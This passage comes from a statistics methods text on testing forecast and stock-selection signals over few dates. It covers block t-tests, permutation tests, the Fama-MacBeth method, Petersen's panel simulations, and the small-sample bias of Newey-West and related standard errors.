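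In simulations with one shock common to all units, the *t* test on blocks rejected a true null 3 to 6 percent of the time, while a test that treated units as independent did so 64 to 85 percent of the time. Having 1,000 dates instead of 50 hardly improved the second test. But every simulated dataset had at least 50 dates, so even the smallest blocks averaged five dates. When errors were persistent and each block had only five dates, the *t* test's rejection rate rose to 11 or 12 percent. Five single years in the middle of a long boom could be at least as dependent on one another as those blocks were.

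The single-year and multi-year tests sometimes agree for IMF forecasts from 1990 to 2019. Qu and colleagues compared the IMF's inflation forecasts with those of private forecasters in up to 86 countries. For current-year inflation, the IMF was significantly more accurate in five or six years, and the private forecasters in none. Luck alone would produce one or two significant years out of 30, in either direction. The tests over all years also favored the IMF, which is evidence against the long-run null as well.

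Their evidence on GDP growth is weaker than they suggest. They group the years into three blocks, before, during and after the global financial crisis, and report a p-value of zero for the IMF against a simple statistical model, which they call very strong evidence. The p-value comes from flipping the signs of the block averages and counting only results strictly larger than the observed one, so it is zero whenever the same forecaster is more accurate in all three blocks. Two equally accurate forecasters would produce this result one time in four. The *t* test with single years as blocks gave p-values of 0.18 for the IMF's spring forecasts and 0.05 for its fall forecasts.

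### Shuffling the signal within a date

A permutation test can check whether the signal worked on the observed dates, and it requires no factor model or assumption of normality. For a single date, the analyst computes the real score, then randomly shuffles the signal values among the units, leaving the outcomes in place, and computes the score again. The analyst repeats the shuffle many times, perhaps 10,000. The p-value is the share of all scores, including the real one, that are at least as far from zero as the real score. With several dates, the analyst shuffles within each date separately and compares the real score averaged across dates with the averages from the shuffles.

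The shuffle tests whether the signal matched the outcomes better than a random assignment would have. It keeps the outcomes in place, along with all the shocks that shaped them, so the test is easy to misread when the signal is in effect a bet on one industry.

Suppose 1,000 firms are split equally among ten industries, and the signal is 1 for energy firms and 0 for all others. Energy firms happen to return 15 percentage points more than the rest this year, and returns within each group have a standard deviation of 30 points. The correlation between signal and return is 0.15. When the signal is shuffled across firms, the correlations have a standard deviation of 0.03, so the real correlation is 4.7 standard deviations from zero, and only about three shuffles in a million would match it. The p-value is tiny because 100 firms chosen at random would almost never do as well as the 100 energy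 firms.

Yet the signal may contain no information about energy prices. If energy's lead over other firms averages zero over many years, the expected correlation next year is zero. Adding more years does not fix the test. Suppose the lead varies independently from year to year with a standard deviation of 15 points. A shuffle test on five years of data would reject at the 5 percent level about two-thirds of the time. These rejections would be correct about the observed dates, but they would all be false positives if the null hypothesis were that the long-run correlation is zero.

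Other ways of shuffling can reveal that the signal is a bet on one industry. Bowles and colleagues exchanged signals only within industries, which raised their p-values. In this example, all energy firms have the same signal, so exchanging signals among them changes nothing, and the p-value is 1. The analyst could also move the favorable signal from one whole industry to another. Even if energy had the highest return of all ten industries, the p-value would be 0.1, because the actual assignment is one of only ten possible.

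Neither method makes the shuffle a test of the long-run null. Suppose a signal ranks the ten industries by how much they gain when interest rates rise. Rates then rise sharply, and the industries finish in exactly that order. Only one of the 3,628,800 possible orders matches perfectly, so even a shuffle of whole industries gives a tiny p-value, although the order may reverse when rates fall.

### Signals that weaken or change sign

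So far *β* has been constant and only the shocks have varied, but a signal's real strength can vary too. A signal might have rank correlations of 0.06, −0.06, 0.06 and −0.06 at four dates with 800 firms each. Its average is zero, so no test of the average will reject. The joint test gives a sum of 11.5, which is above the threshold of 9.5 for four dates, so it rejects the every-date null. The signal was related to returns, but an investor could have profited only by knowing in advance when to reverse it.

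*Comparing Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, by Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan, proposes a way to compare forecasts when their relative accuracy depends on economic conditions. Such a method could show that a signal works only in expansions. But five yearly dates may include four in expansions and only one in a recession, and a researcher then cannot separate the effect of recessions from everything else that happened that year.

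Variation in a signal's strength can also make its average over a few years very different from its long-run average. Suppose a signal's expected correlation is 0.06 in ordinary years and −0.14 in crisis years, and one year in five is a crisis. The long-run average is 0.02. A run of five years has a 33 percent chance of containing no crisis, and the average score would then be around 0.06, three times the long-run figure. Adding more firms to the sample would make that estimate more precise but would not move it closer to 0.02.

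Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, describes a machine-learning model that ranked up to 100 US stocks exposed to artificial intelligence. Its median rank correlation with returns over the next 20 trading days was about 0.09 through 2023. But at a 90-day horizon, the yearly average was about −0.07 in 2021 and roughly zero in 2024. Sanderink attributes both results to changes in which stocks investors favored. However, a year has room for fewer than three separate 90-day windows, and with 100 stocks, firm-level noise alone gives an average of three scores a standard error of about 0.06. The 2021 average is just over one standard error below zero, so the model may have failed that year or may only have been unlucky.

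### Choosing the question

Whether the signal worked on the observed dates is a question about what happened, and it has a definite answer even if those years were unlike any others. Testing it therefore does not require stationarity, the assumption that the signal's behavior follows the same probability distribution over time. Economists use such tests to study particular episodes. In *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?*, Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2020) distinguish forecasting skill in a particular event from skill at forecasting one variable or many variables.

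A date-by-date test can also show when a forecast broke down. The IMF's fall forecasts of next year's inflation should be better than its spring forecasts because they use six more months of information. Qu and colleagues found that the fall forecasts were better in almost every year but significantly worse in 2009, a failure that an average over all years would have hidden. They explain that a sharp shock can reverse the trends that the later forecast assumes.

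Dating a breakdown quickly is harder, because the analyst has to wait for outcomes. Sanderink tried to shorten the wait by checking the 20-day rankings against returns over the first five days. This monitor detected 10 of 21 breakdowns that came without visible changes in the model's inputs, while one based on full 20-day returns, set to the same false-alarm rate, detected 5. When both detected a breakdown, the five-day monitor typically did so 25 trading days earlier.

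A signal's recent failure does not necessarily mean it will fail on the next date. In the same study, a rule that stopped trading after poor rank correlations reduced the strategy's Sharpe ratio from 2.73 to 1.93. Some of the periods it skipped were profitable.

An investor deciding whether to use a signal next year needs an answer to the long-run question. To answer it, the analyst must assume that the observed dates are a fair sample from a wider run of dates that includes next year, and including more firms can't justify that assumption. The analyst also has to define the wider run, because five years of rising technology shares may be a reasonable sample of technology booms but a poor sample of stock-market years in general. Even if the analyst rejects the long-run null using the signal's scores from 2021 to 2025, using the signal in 2027 still requires a reason to think that 2027 will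 resemble those years in whatever made the signal work.

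## Averaging date by date: the Fama-MacBeth method

If the analyst accepts the observed dates as a fair sample, the simplest test of the long-run null treats each date as a single observation. Eugene Fama and James MacBeth introduced this approach in 1973 to test the capital asset pricing model, a theory of how a stock's expected return depends on its risk. It has four steps:

1. At each cutoff date, compute one score across all units. Fama and MacBeth used the cross-sectional slope, but a rank correlation or a loss difference works the same way.
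2. Average the scores.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of dates. This is the standard error.
4. Divide the average by its standard error, and compare the result with Student's *t* distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are dates.

The number of units plays no part after the first step. Common shocks enter the standard error through the spread of the scores, so the analyst doesn't have to model how firms are correlated within a date. (In balanced data, clustering standard errors by date gives essentially the same answer.)

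### The test on five scores

The five rank correlations in the running example differ from their mean of 0.04 by 0.04, −0.02, 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01. The squared differences add up to 0.0050. Dividing by four and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.0354, so the standard error is 0.0158 and the *t* statistic is 2.53. With four degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.065.

An analyst who wrongly used the normal distribution would get 0.011, which is the p-value for the observed-average null.

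The 95 percent confidence interval is 0.04 ± 2.78 × 0.0158, or about −0.004 to 0.084. It just includes zero, but it also includes 0.08, which would be an excellent signal in stock selection.

The table gives the 5 percent threshold for other numbers of dates. The third column shows the smallest significant average in standard deviations of the scores, which is the threshold divided by the square root of the number of dates. The last column shows how often an analyst who used 1.96 instead would reject a true null hypothesis.

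| Dates | 5 percent threshold for *t* | Average needed, in standard deviations | False rejections with 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 | 19% |
| 4 | 3.18 | 1.59 | 14% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 | 12% |
| 6 | 2.57 | 1.05 | 11% |
| 8 | 2.36 | 0.84 | 9% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 | 8% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47 | 6% |

In the running example, the average is 1.13 standard deviations, just short of the 1.24 needed. A one-sided test, which looks only for positive averages, has a t-statistic threshold of 2.13 with five dates and would reject (p = 0.032). The analyst can use it only if they chose it before seeing the results and would have treated even a strongly negative average as no finding.

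### Leaving out one date

With so few scores, a single date can decide the result. Repeating the test five times, leaving out a different date each time, shows how much the result depends on each one.

| Cutoff date left out | Its score | Average of the other four | *t* | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2020 | 0.08 | 0.030 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 31 December 2021 | 0.02 | 0.045 | 2.32 | 0.10 |
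| 31 December 2022 | 0.06 | 0.035 | 1.81 | 0.17 |
| 31 December 2023 | −0.01 | 0.053 | 4.20 | 0.025 |
| 31 December 2024 | 0.05 | 0.038 | 1.86 | 0.16 |

Without the one negative date, the result is significant at the 5 percent level, even though the threshold rises to 3.18. The average goes up by about a third and the standard deviation falls from 0.035 to 0.025. But excluding a date because of its score makes the p-value meaningless. An analyst could easily find a reason why 2024 was unusual for stocks, but could have found one for any other year too, and would probably not have looked if the 2024 score had been 0.09.

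The check is still useful as a description. The average stays between 0.030 and 0.053 whichever date is left out, so no single date produced it.

### Dates with unequal variances

Student derived the *t* distribution for normal observations with equal variances, but the variances of date-level scores are rarely equal. One year may have 300 firms and another 900, and slopes are noisier in years when returns are widely dispersed. This hardly matters with hundreds of dates, because the test then depends only on the average variance. With five dates, it isn't obvious that the threshold of 2.78 still applies.

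Bakirov and Székely (2006), in *Student's t-Test for Gaussian Scale Mixtures*, proved that a two-sided *t*-test at the 5 percent level rejects a true null at most 5 percent of the time if the scores are independent and normal with the same mean, whatever their variances. For a given threshold, the test rejects a true null most often when some of the scores share one variance and the rest have zero variance. At significance levels up to about 8.3 percent, the worst case is when all the scores share the same variance, and Student's threshold is exact in that case.

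An extreme case shows why unequal variances make the test cautious. Suppose one date is so noisy that the other scores are practically zero compared with its score, *x*. With *n* dates, the average is *x*/*n* and the standard error is |*x*|/*n*, so *t* is 1 or −1 however large *x* is. Similarly, raising the best score in the running example from 0.08 to 0.30 more than doubles the average, to 0.084, but lowers *t* from 2.53 to 1.52.

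Bakirov and Székely's formula gives the size of the test in such cases. With five dates, if one score has no variance and the other four have equal variances, the test rejects a true null 3.3 percent of the time. If two scores have no variance, it never rejects, because *t* cannot exceed 2.45. This limit also prevents a signal that works at three dates and scores exactly zero at the other two from reaching significance, however many units each date has. The problem is smaller with more dates. Ibragimov and Müller, in *t−statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference*, calculate that with 16 observations the size does not drop much below 4 percent in the patterns of unequal variance they consider.

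Ibragimov and Müller used the theorem to justify the Fama-MacBeth method on short panels (data on many units over a few dates). The method was already in routine use, but they knew of no formal argument for it when the number of dates is small. The usual justifications for standard errors let the number of independent groups grow without limit, so they don't apply when there are only five. Ibragimov and Müller's argument requires only that the scores be independent, centered on the same true value and approximately normal.

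The theorem also covers many distributions with fatter tails than the normal. In these distributions, each year's score can be generated by first drawing a standard deviation at random and then drawing a normal score with that standard deviation. Given the standard deviations, the scores are normal with unequal variances, so the test is valid whatever the standard deviations were, and therefore valid overall. The standard deviations can even be related from year to year, so the test remains valid when turbulent years cluster, as long as the scores' signs remain unpredictable. Distributions of this type are all symmetric, and they include Student's *t* and the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so fat that it has no mean.

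The assumption of normality needs more care in a signal test than in many other applications. Ibragimov and Müller rely mainly on the central limit theorem, by which an average of many independent observations is approximately normal. The theorem covers the noise from individual firms but not a common shock, which enters each date's score once and does not average out. Ibragimov and Müller discuss a similar case, a survey of villages in which all households in a village are alike, and conclude that the test then depends on the distribution of the villages. A signal test likewise depends on the distribution of the shocks.

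### Correlated dates

In the earlier example of a long technology boom, the correlation between yearly scores was 0.5 for adjacent years and halved with each additional year of separation. The true standard error of a five-year average is then about 1.8 times what the formula typically gives.

Weak correlation is less of a problem. Ibragimov and Müller find that with four dates of equal variance, a test at the 5 percent level rejects a true null more than 7.5 percent of the time only if the correlation between neighboring dates exceeds 0.18. The test remains reliable under stronger correlation when the variances are unequal. In their most unequal cases, where some scores have a standard deviation five times that of others, the correlation has to exceed 0.4 before the test rejects a true null more than 5 percent of the time. Correlation that doesn't fade with distance is worse, and if every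 pair of five scores has a correlation of 0.2, the test rejects a true null 14 percent of the time.

Some researchers apply a Newey-West correction to the series of scores, which requires estimating the correlations between scores on different dates. Ibragimov and Müller instead suggest the *t*-test on blocks of consecutive dates described earlier. In their simulations of 50 units over 25 periods, the test with four blocks rejected a true null at most 5.4 percent of the time when persistence from one period to the next was 0.7 or lower, and about 10 percent of the time when it was 0.9. With eight blocks and a persistence of 0.9, it rejected a true null about 17 percent of the time.

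Five dates leave little room for this remedy. Two blocks have one degree of freedom between them, and the threshold is 12.7.

The analyst can't determine the right block length from the scores, either, and has to justify it from knowledge of the subject. Ibragimov and Müller show that if a rule for choosing blocks from the data gains power when short blocks are safe, it must reject a true null hypothesis too often in some cases where they are not. With forty years of exchange rates, they think a researcher could defend eight-year blocks but not four-year ones, because of business cycles.

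### A rare crash

Symmetric extremes make the *t*-test reject too rarely, but rare extremes in one direction can make it reject far too often. For example, a signal that fails in crisis years, like the one in the previous section, might have an expected rank correlation of 0.04 in ordinary years and −0.16 in crises, again with 800 firms at each date. If one year in five is a crisis, the long-run average correlation is zero, so the long-run null is true.

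In the 33 percent of five-year runs without a crisis, the scores scatter around 0.04 with a standard deviation of about 0.035, like those in the running example. The test rejects in about half of these runs. When a crisis occurs, the low score usually widens the standard error so much that the test doesn't reject. Overall, the 5 percent test rejects about 16 percent of the time, nearly always in the signal's favor, even though the signal's long-run average score is zero.

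Dropping the crisis year as an outlier makes the problem worse. Another 41 percent of five-year runs contain exactly one crisis, and without it only four ordinary years remain. An analyst willing to drop one crisis year would see an apparently useful signal in nearly three-quarters of all runs.

Ibragimov and Müller simulated strongly skewed data. With 128 independent observations in four groups, the test rejected a true null 5.4 percent of the time, compared with 5.0 percent for normal data. The difference was small because each group result was an average of 32 observations, which removed most of the skewness. This is reassuring about skewed returns of individual firms, but not about market crashes, because a crash is a single draw for each date and averaging across firms does not remove its skewness.

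### Dates with few units

The method gives every date the same weight, whether its score comes from 20 firms or 800. If the signal is uninformative, the rank correlation has a standard deviation from firm-level noise of about 0.035 with 800 firms and 0.23 with 20. Suppose four dates have 800 firms each, a fifth has 20, and there are no common shocks. The standard error of the average is then 0.048, and leaving out the fifth date would lower it to 0.018. The test is valid either way, because the theorem allows unequal variances, but it would miss most useful signals if the 20-firm date were included.

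An analyst can therefore set a minimum number of units per date, provided the rule depends on the number of units and not on the score. The analyst can also weight the dates. Ibragimov and Müller note that the *t*-test remains valid if the analyst multiplies each score by a weight chosen without looking at the scores, though very unequal weights can leave the test with little power.

Weighting dates by their number of firms would usually give too much weight to the larger ones. A date with 800 firms would get 40 times the weight of one with 20, but if common shocks also move each score by about 0.1, the larger date's score would be less than six times as precise.

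When the score is a slope, it may not be normally distributed even with thousands of units. *Liquidity Premium and Investment Horizons* (Aldridge, 2026) studied US stock returns from 2020 to 2025, using about 438,000 monthly observations. The returns had a standard deviation of 39 percent, but the largest was about 7,400 percent. In a month with 6,000 firms, if the firm with that return had a signal one standard deviation above average, it alone would move the slope by about two and a half times the slope's usual firm-level noise. A rank correlation limits this effect because it uses only the return's rank, not its size.

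### Lasting differences between units

Fama and MacBeth designed their method for shocks that hit many firms in the same period. It fails when the same firms do well at every date for reasons unrelated to the signal. Petersen measured how badly it fails in *Estimating Standard Errors in Finance Panel Data Sets* by simulating 5,000 datasets, each with 500 firms over ten years. The outcome was the signal multiplied by a true slope of 1, plus an error. Both the signal and the error had a part that stayed fixed for each firm and a part that changed every year, and he varied the fixed part's share of the variance.

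With a share of one half in both, the Fama-MacBeth slopes had a standard deviation of 0.0509 across datasets, but the average estimated standard error was only 0.0238. The estimated slope was more than 2.58 estimated standard errors from the true slope in 24.6 percent of the datasets, compared with the 1 percent expected under a normal distribution. With a share of three-quarters in both, the standard deviation of the slopes rose to 0.0699 while the average estimated standard error fell to 0.0183, and half of the datasets exceeded the 2.58 threshold.

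The estimate falls because lasting advantages shift every year's slope alike, which leaves less of the variance to show up as differences between years. Petersen derives the true variance of the average slope, which is approximately

*σ*²/(*N*·*T*·*s*²) × (1 + (*T* − 1)·*ρ*ₓ·*ρ*ₑ)

Here *N* is the number of firms, *T* the number of years, *σ* the standard deviation of the errors and *s* that of the signal. The permanent share of the variance is *ρ*ₓ for the signal and *ρ*ₑ for the errors. The product *ρ*ₓ*ρ*ₑ is also the correlation between the slopes of any two years. If either share is zero, the extra term disappears.

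It follows that more dates can make the *test* worse, even though they make the *average* somewhat more precise. With both shares at one half, any two yearly slopes have a correlation of 0.25. A 5 percent test with the correct *t* threshold then rejects a true null about 16 percent of the time with five dates and 31 percent with ten. (The same calculation reproduces Petersen's 24.6 percent.)

Correcting for the correlation between successive slopes doesn't solve the problem, because the analyst can measure that correlation only around the sample average. In Petersen's simulations with permanent firm effects, the estimated correlation averaged −0.12, although the true one was positive. The correction therefore made the standard errors even smaller on average, and the share of datasets with a t-statistic beyond 2.58 rose from 25 to 32 percent. The correction helped when the firm effects faded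 over time, but not enough. When the effects kept 90 percent of their strength from one year to the next, it reduced the share from 47 to 29 percent.

When Petersen replaced the firm effects with shocks common to all firms in a year, which the method was designed to handle, the estimated standard errors were close to the true ones. About 3 percent of the datasets still passed 2.58, because that threshold is too low for ten dates. A *t* distribution with nine degrees of freedom exceeds 2.58 in absolute value about 3 percent of the time, and the correct 1 percent threshold is 3.25.

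Whether lasting differences matter depends on the outcome being predicted. Stock returns persist little from one period to the next, so a nearly fixed ranking of firms need not invalidate the test. Debt levels, profit margins and countries' growth rates are more persistent. Petersen surveyed 207 articles published in three leading finance journals from 2001 to 2004. Of those that adjusted for correlated errors, 34 percent used the Fama-MacBeth method, and some recommended it for repeated observations of the same firm, the situation it can't handle. An analyst forecasting a persistent outcome could predict its change, or its difference from the unit's own past average, which would remove much of the lasting differences.

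### From months to years

Most current applications have far more dates than the running example. Yılkı (2026), in *Supply Chain Propagation of Textual Signals*, used a language model to turn the annual reports of 255 large US firms into numbers, then blended each firm's numbers with those of its suppliers. Yılkı tested the signal on 155 monthly cross-sections, each with at least 20 firms, and reported a *t* statistic of −2.64 with Newey-West standard errors. Aldridge used 58 months to test two measures of how strongly trading moves a stock's price, and reported *t* statistics of −2.27 and −2.25.

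With that many dates, Student's correction is minor. The 5 percent threshold is 1.98 for 155 months and 2.00 for 58. If the monthly scores are independent, combining them into yearly averages leaves the *t* statistic about the same on average, but the threshold rises. Aldridge's 58 months contain only four complete years, for which the threshold is 3.18. A *t* statistic of −2.27 has a p-value of about 0.03 with 58 months and 0.11 with four years. Yılkı's 155 months contain twelve complete years, and −2.64 would still be significant, with a p-value of 0.023 instead of 0.009. (Neither figure allows for the choice of this signal from ten candidates by its significance in the full sample.)

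The average of 155 scores is also close to normally distributed even if the individual scores are somewhat skewed, and a sample that long probably includes a few bad months. With five yearly scores, the analyst must assume the scores themselves are close to symmetric. Correlation is also easier to check in a long series. Yılkı expects the monthly slopes to be correlated because each annual report supplies the same signal for twelve months. But by Petersen's formula, a fixed signal creates correlation only if the errors also persist, and errors in monthly stock returns mostly don't. Consistent with the formula, correcting for correlation in one version of the test changed the *t* statistic only from −2.80 to −2.60.

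The method has little power in a short sample, even if scores are frequent. Bowles and colleagues report Fama-MacBeth tests alongside their pooled regressions, but warn that these tests probably have low power with only a few months of data.

A test that uses monthly scores still needs to cover a long span of time. The 58 months in Aldridge's study, between 2020 and 2025, include only one steep rise in interest rates. If the signal depends on interest rates, those months don't provide the 58 independent trials that the threshold of 2.00 assumes.

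## Newey-West standard errors in a very short series

The Fama-MacBeth standard error assumes that scores at different dates are uncorrelated. Many researchers relax this assumption with a Newey-West standard error, which adds down-weighted estimates of the correlation between nearby dates. In a long series, this can raise a standard error that is too small, but with five dates it usually lowers the standard error. In the running example, switching to Newey-West cuts the p-value from 0.065 to 0.00003.

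### The formula

Let *γ*₀ be the variance of a single score and *γ*ⱼ the covariance between scores *j* dates apart. The average of *T* scores then has variance

(1/*T*) × [*γ*₀ + 2 × the sum of (1 − *j*/*T*)·*γ*ⱼ for *j* from 1 to *T* − 1]

If the dates are independent, every *γ*ⱼ is zero and the variance is *γ*₀/*T*, whose square root is the ordinary standard error. If good years tend to follow good years, the covariances are positive and the average is less precise.

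The analyst has to estimate these covariances from the scores. Write *u*ₜ for the score at date *t* minus the sample average. The estimated covariance at lag *j* is

*g*ⱼ = (1/*T*) × the sum of *u*ₜ·*u*ₜ₊ⱼ for *t* from 1 to *T* − *j*

With *L* lags, the Newey-West estimate is

*V* = *g*₀ + 2 × the sum of (1 − *j*/(*L* + 1))·*g*ⱼ for *j* from 1 to *L*

and the standard error is √(*V*/*T*).

*V* estimates the long-run variance, which in a long series is *T* times the variance of the average. Its first term, *g*₀, is the ordinary variance of the scores, with a divisor of *T* instead of *T* − 1. The factor 1 − *j*/(*L* + 1) is the Bartlett weight, which falls in a straight line from 1 at lag zero to 0 at lag *L* + 1. If *L* = 1, the weight at lag one is 1/2. If *L* = 2, the weights at lags one and two are 2/3 and 1/3.

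The weights limit the influence of distant lags, which the analyst estimates from only a few pairs of dates. They also prevent *V* from being negative, as Newey and West (1986) intended in *A Simple, Positive Semi-Definite, Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Consistent Covariance Matrix*.

When the scores are differences in loss between two forecasts, their average divided by its standard error is the test statistic of the Diebold–Mariano test, introduced in 1995. Much of the evidence on short series comes from studies of that test.

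### Why the estimate is too small

Deviations from a sample average must sum to zero. If one score is above the average, the others must average below it, so estimated covariances tend to be negative even when the true ones are zero.

For independent scores with variance *σ*², any two deviations have a covariance of −*σ*²/*T*. The formula for *g*ⱼ adds up *T* − *j* such products and divides by *T*, so on average

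*g*ⱼ = −(*T* − *j*)/*T*² × *σ*²

By the same reasoning, *g*₀ averages (*T* − 1)/*T* × *σ*². With five dates, *g*₀ averages 0.80 times the true variance and *g*₁ averages −0.16 times it. With one lag, *g*₁ has a weight of 1/2, so *V* averages 0.80 + 2 × 1/2 × (−0.16), or 64 percent of the true variance. This rises to 81 percent with ten dates and 90 percent with twenty. Dividing by *T* − 1 instead of *T* would raise the 64 percent to 80, but would not remove the bias from the added covariance.

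A variance estimate that is too small on average and varies a lot from sample to sample produces many false rejections. With five independent, normally distributed scores and a signal that has no information, the one-lag Newey-West statistic exceeds 1.96 in absolute value 21 percent of the time. It exceeds Student's threshold of 2.78 about 11 percent of the time, whereas the ordinary *t* statistic exceeds that threshold exactly 5 percent of the time.

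The correction also fails when the dates really are correlated, which is the case it was designed for. In the earlier example of a long technology boom, the true covariance between neighboring scores is half the variance, but with five dates the estimated covariance averages only 2 percent of the variance. The true standard error is then about twice what the one-lag Newey-West formula typically gives, which is slightly worse than the ratio of 1.8 for the ordinary formula.

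### One lag in the running example

The deviations computed earlier were 0.04, −0.02, 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01, with squares adding up to 0.0050, so *g*₀ is 0.00100. The four products of neighboring deviations are −0.0008, −0.0004, −0.0010 and −0.0005, which add up to −0.0027, so *g*₁ is −0.00054. With one lag,

*V* = 0.00100 + 2 × 1/2 × (−0.00054) = 0.00046

The Newey-West standard error is √(0.00046/5), or 0.0096, compared with 0.0158 from the ordinary formula. This raises the *t* statistic from 2.53 to 4.17. The p-value is 0.00003 under the normal distribution, which is standard with Newey-West, and 0.014 under Student's *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom.

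| Lags | Average *V* for independent dates, as a share of the truth | Standard error in the example | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.0141 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 64% | 0.0096 | 4.17 |
| 2 | 51% | 0.0105 | 3.83 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.0086 | 4.65 |
| 4 | 32% | 0.0077 | 5.20 |

The standard error is so small because the scores alternate above and below their average. If a good year really tended to be followed by a bad one, the highs and lows would cancel and the average would be very precise. The formula estimates this tendency from the scores, but five numbers often alternate by chance.

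The Newey-West statistic depends heavily on the order of the scores. The ordinary *t* statistic is 2.53 in any order, but the one-lag Newey-West statistic is 2.39 if the scores run −0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.06, and 6.32 if they run 0.06, −0.01, 0.08, 0.02, 0.05. Five scores have 60 different orders if an order and its reverse count as one. The Newey-West statistic is at least as large as the example's 4.17 in 13 of the 60, so the example's pattern is not unusual. It exceeds Student's threshold of 2.78 in 44 of the 60.

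### Variances below zero

Some researchers leave out the Bartlett weights and give every included lag a weight of 1. Investment researchers call the result a Hansen-Hodrick standard error, after Lars Hansen and Robert Hodrick. Diebold and Mariano recommended the same estimate, with *h* − 1 lags, for forecasts made *h* periods ahead, because the errors of optimal forecasts can be correlated only if the forecasts' horizons overlap, and the horizons of forecasts made *h* or more periods apart do not.

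In the running example, the unweighted estimate with one lag is

0.00100 + 2 × (−0.00054) = −0.00008

With one lag, the variance estimate is negative, so we can't compute a standard error or run the test. With two lags the estimate is 0.00072, which gives a *t* statistic of 3.33, and with three it is negative again. With all four lags it is exactly zero for any five scores, because the full sum is the square of the summed deviations from the mean, and those deviations sum to zero. With five independent, normal scores, the one-lag estimate is negative about 18 percent of the time.

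Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, used simulations to measure how often the unweighted variance estimate is negative. With eight forecasts and no serial correlation in the errors, it was negative 7 percent of the time for forecasts two periods ahead and 42 percent of the time for forecasts six periods ahead. With 16 forecasts, the six-period figure was 22 percent. They also cite two published studies that got negative estimates from real data, with 18 and 24 forecasts.

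Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite and automatically rejects the null hypothesis. They thought negative estimates would be rare. With eight forecasts made six periods ahead, Harvey and colleagues found that a test at the 10 percent level with this rule rejected a true null 45 to 47 percent of the time. Never rejecting when the estimate is negative kept the rate between 5 and 9 percent in the same cases, but the test then had low power.

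Bartlett weights prevent negative variance estimates, but the test remains unreliable. In the same simulations, a test that always used Bartlett weights with *h* − 1 lags and a Student's *t* threshold rejected a true null 15 percent of the time when errors were uncorrelated and forecasts were two periods ahead. The rate was 47 percent when errors were strongly correlated and forecasts were six periods ahead.

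### Overlapping windows

Researchers often use Newey-West because their outcome windows overlap. The overlap creates serial correlation of a known form, but the Bartlett weights leave part of it out of the standard error.

In the earlier example of monthly cutoff dates, a one-year horizon and an unchanging ranking, neighboring scores had a correlation of 11/12. The correlation falls by 1/12 with each further month and is zero from lag 12 on. In units of the variance of one score, the true long-run variance is

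1 + 2 × (11/12 + 10/12 + … + 1/12) = 12

With eleven lags, the Bartlett weights are also 11/12, 10/12 and so on, so the formula adds up the squares of these fractions and gives 8.0 instead of 12. With five lags it gives 5.0. These figures assume an unlimited sample, where every covariance is estimated perfectly. Even then, a test at the 5 percent level would reject a true null 11 percent of the time with eleven lags and 20 percent with five. Using 23 lags raises the estimate to 10.0 and lowers the false rejection rate to 7 percent.

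In a short sample, the negative bias in the estimated covariances lowers the estimate further. With the running example's 60 monthly cutoff dates, the formula should give 11.2, but with eleven lags it averages about 5.5. The standard error is therefore about 30 percent too small, even though the number of lags matches the overlap.

A common textbook rule makes things worse by setting the bandwidth, the number of lags plus one, to 0.75 times the cube root of the number of observations. For 60 scores, this gives a bandwidth of three, or two lags. Even in an unlimited sample, two lags would pick up only 2.8 of the 12.

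The unweighted estimate with eleven lags would give the full 12 in an unlimited sample, which is the main argument for Hansen-Hodrick standard errors. In a short sample, however, the estimated variance can be negative.

### Correcting the bias

The simplest repair is a correction that David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold published in 1997. For forecasts made *h* periods ahead, the analyst computes the Diebold–Mariano statistic with the unweighted variance and multiplies it by the square root of

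[*T* + 1 − 2*h* + *h*(*h* − 1)/*T*] / *T*

The analyst then compares the result with Student's *t* distribution with *T* − 1 degrees of freedom instead of the normal distribution.

The expression in the formula is the share of the true variance that the unweighted estimate captures on average when the scores are independent. For *T* = 5 and *h* = 2 it is 0.48, which matches the 0.80 − 2 × 0.16 calculated from the average covariances. For *h* = 1 it is 0.80, and the correction brings the zero-lag statistic in the running example from 2.83 back to 2.53. The corrected test for separate yearly periods is therefore the Fama-MacBeth test.

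The correction removes the average bias only when the scores are independent. It doesn't prevent negative variance estimates or account for correlation that the original estimate missed.

### New thresholds for a noisy variance

The usual theory behind Newey-West assumes that the number of lags becomes a negligible fraction of the sample as the sample grows. Under that assumption, the variance estimate *V* converges to the true long-run variance, which justifies the threshold of 1.96. But in a short series, one or two lags are a large fraction of the sample and *V* is very noisy.

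In 2005, Nicholas Kiefer and Timothy Vogelsang published an alternative that holds the fraction fixed. Let *b* be the bandwidth, *L* + 1, divided by the number of dates. If *b* stays the same as the sample grows, *V* remains random however large the sample is, and the *t* statistic has fatter tails than the normal distribution. For Bartlett weights, the "fixed-*b*" threshold for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level is approximately

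1.9600 + 2.9694·*b* + 0.4160·*b*² − 0.5324·*b*³

Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, give an example with 128 observations and a bandwidth of 5, where *b* is 0.039 and the threshold rises only to 2.08. If the bandwidth equals the number of observations, *b* is 1 and the threshold is 4.81.

Another approach replaces the covariances with waves. The analyst multiplies the scores by a cosine wave that completes half a cycle over the sample, then by one that completes a full cycle, and so on:

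*c*ⱼ = √(2/*T*) × the sum of *d*ₜ·cos[*πj*(*t* − 1/2)/*T*] for *t* from 1 to *T*

Here *d*ₜ is the score at date *t*. The average of *c*ⱼ² over the first *B* waves estimates the long-run variance. Good and bad spells that last several periods show up as slow waves, so an estimate from the slowest few waves captures these spells and is hardly affected by rapid alternation. The *t* statistic then follows Student's distribution with *B* degrees of freedom, so the analyst can use an ordinary table. Using all *T* − 1 waves gives the ordinary sample variance and the Fama-MacBeth test again.

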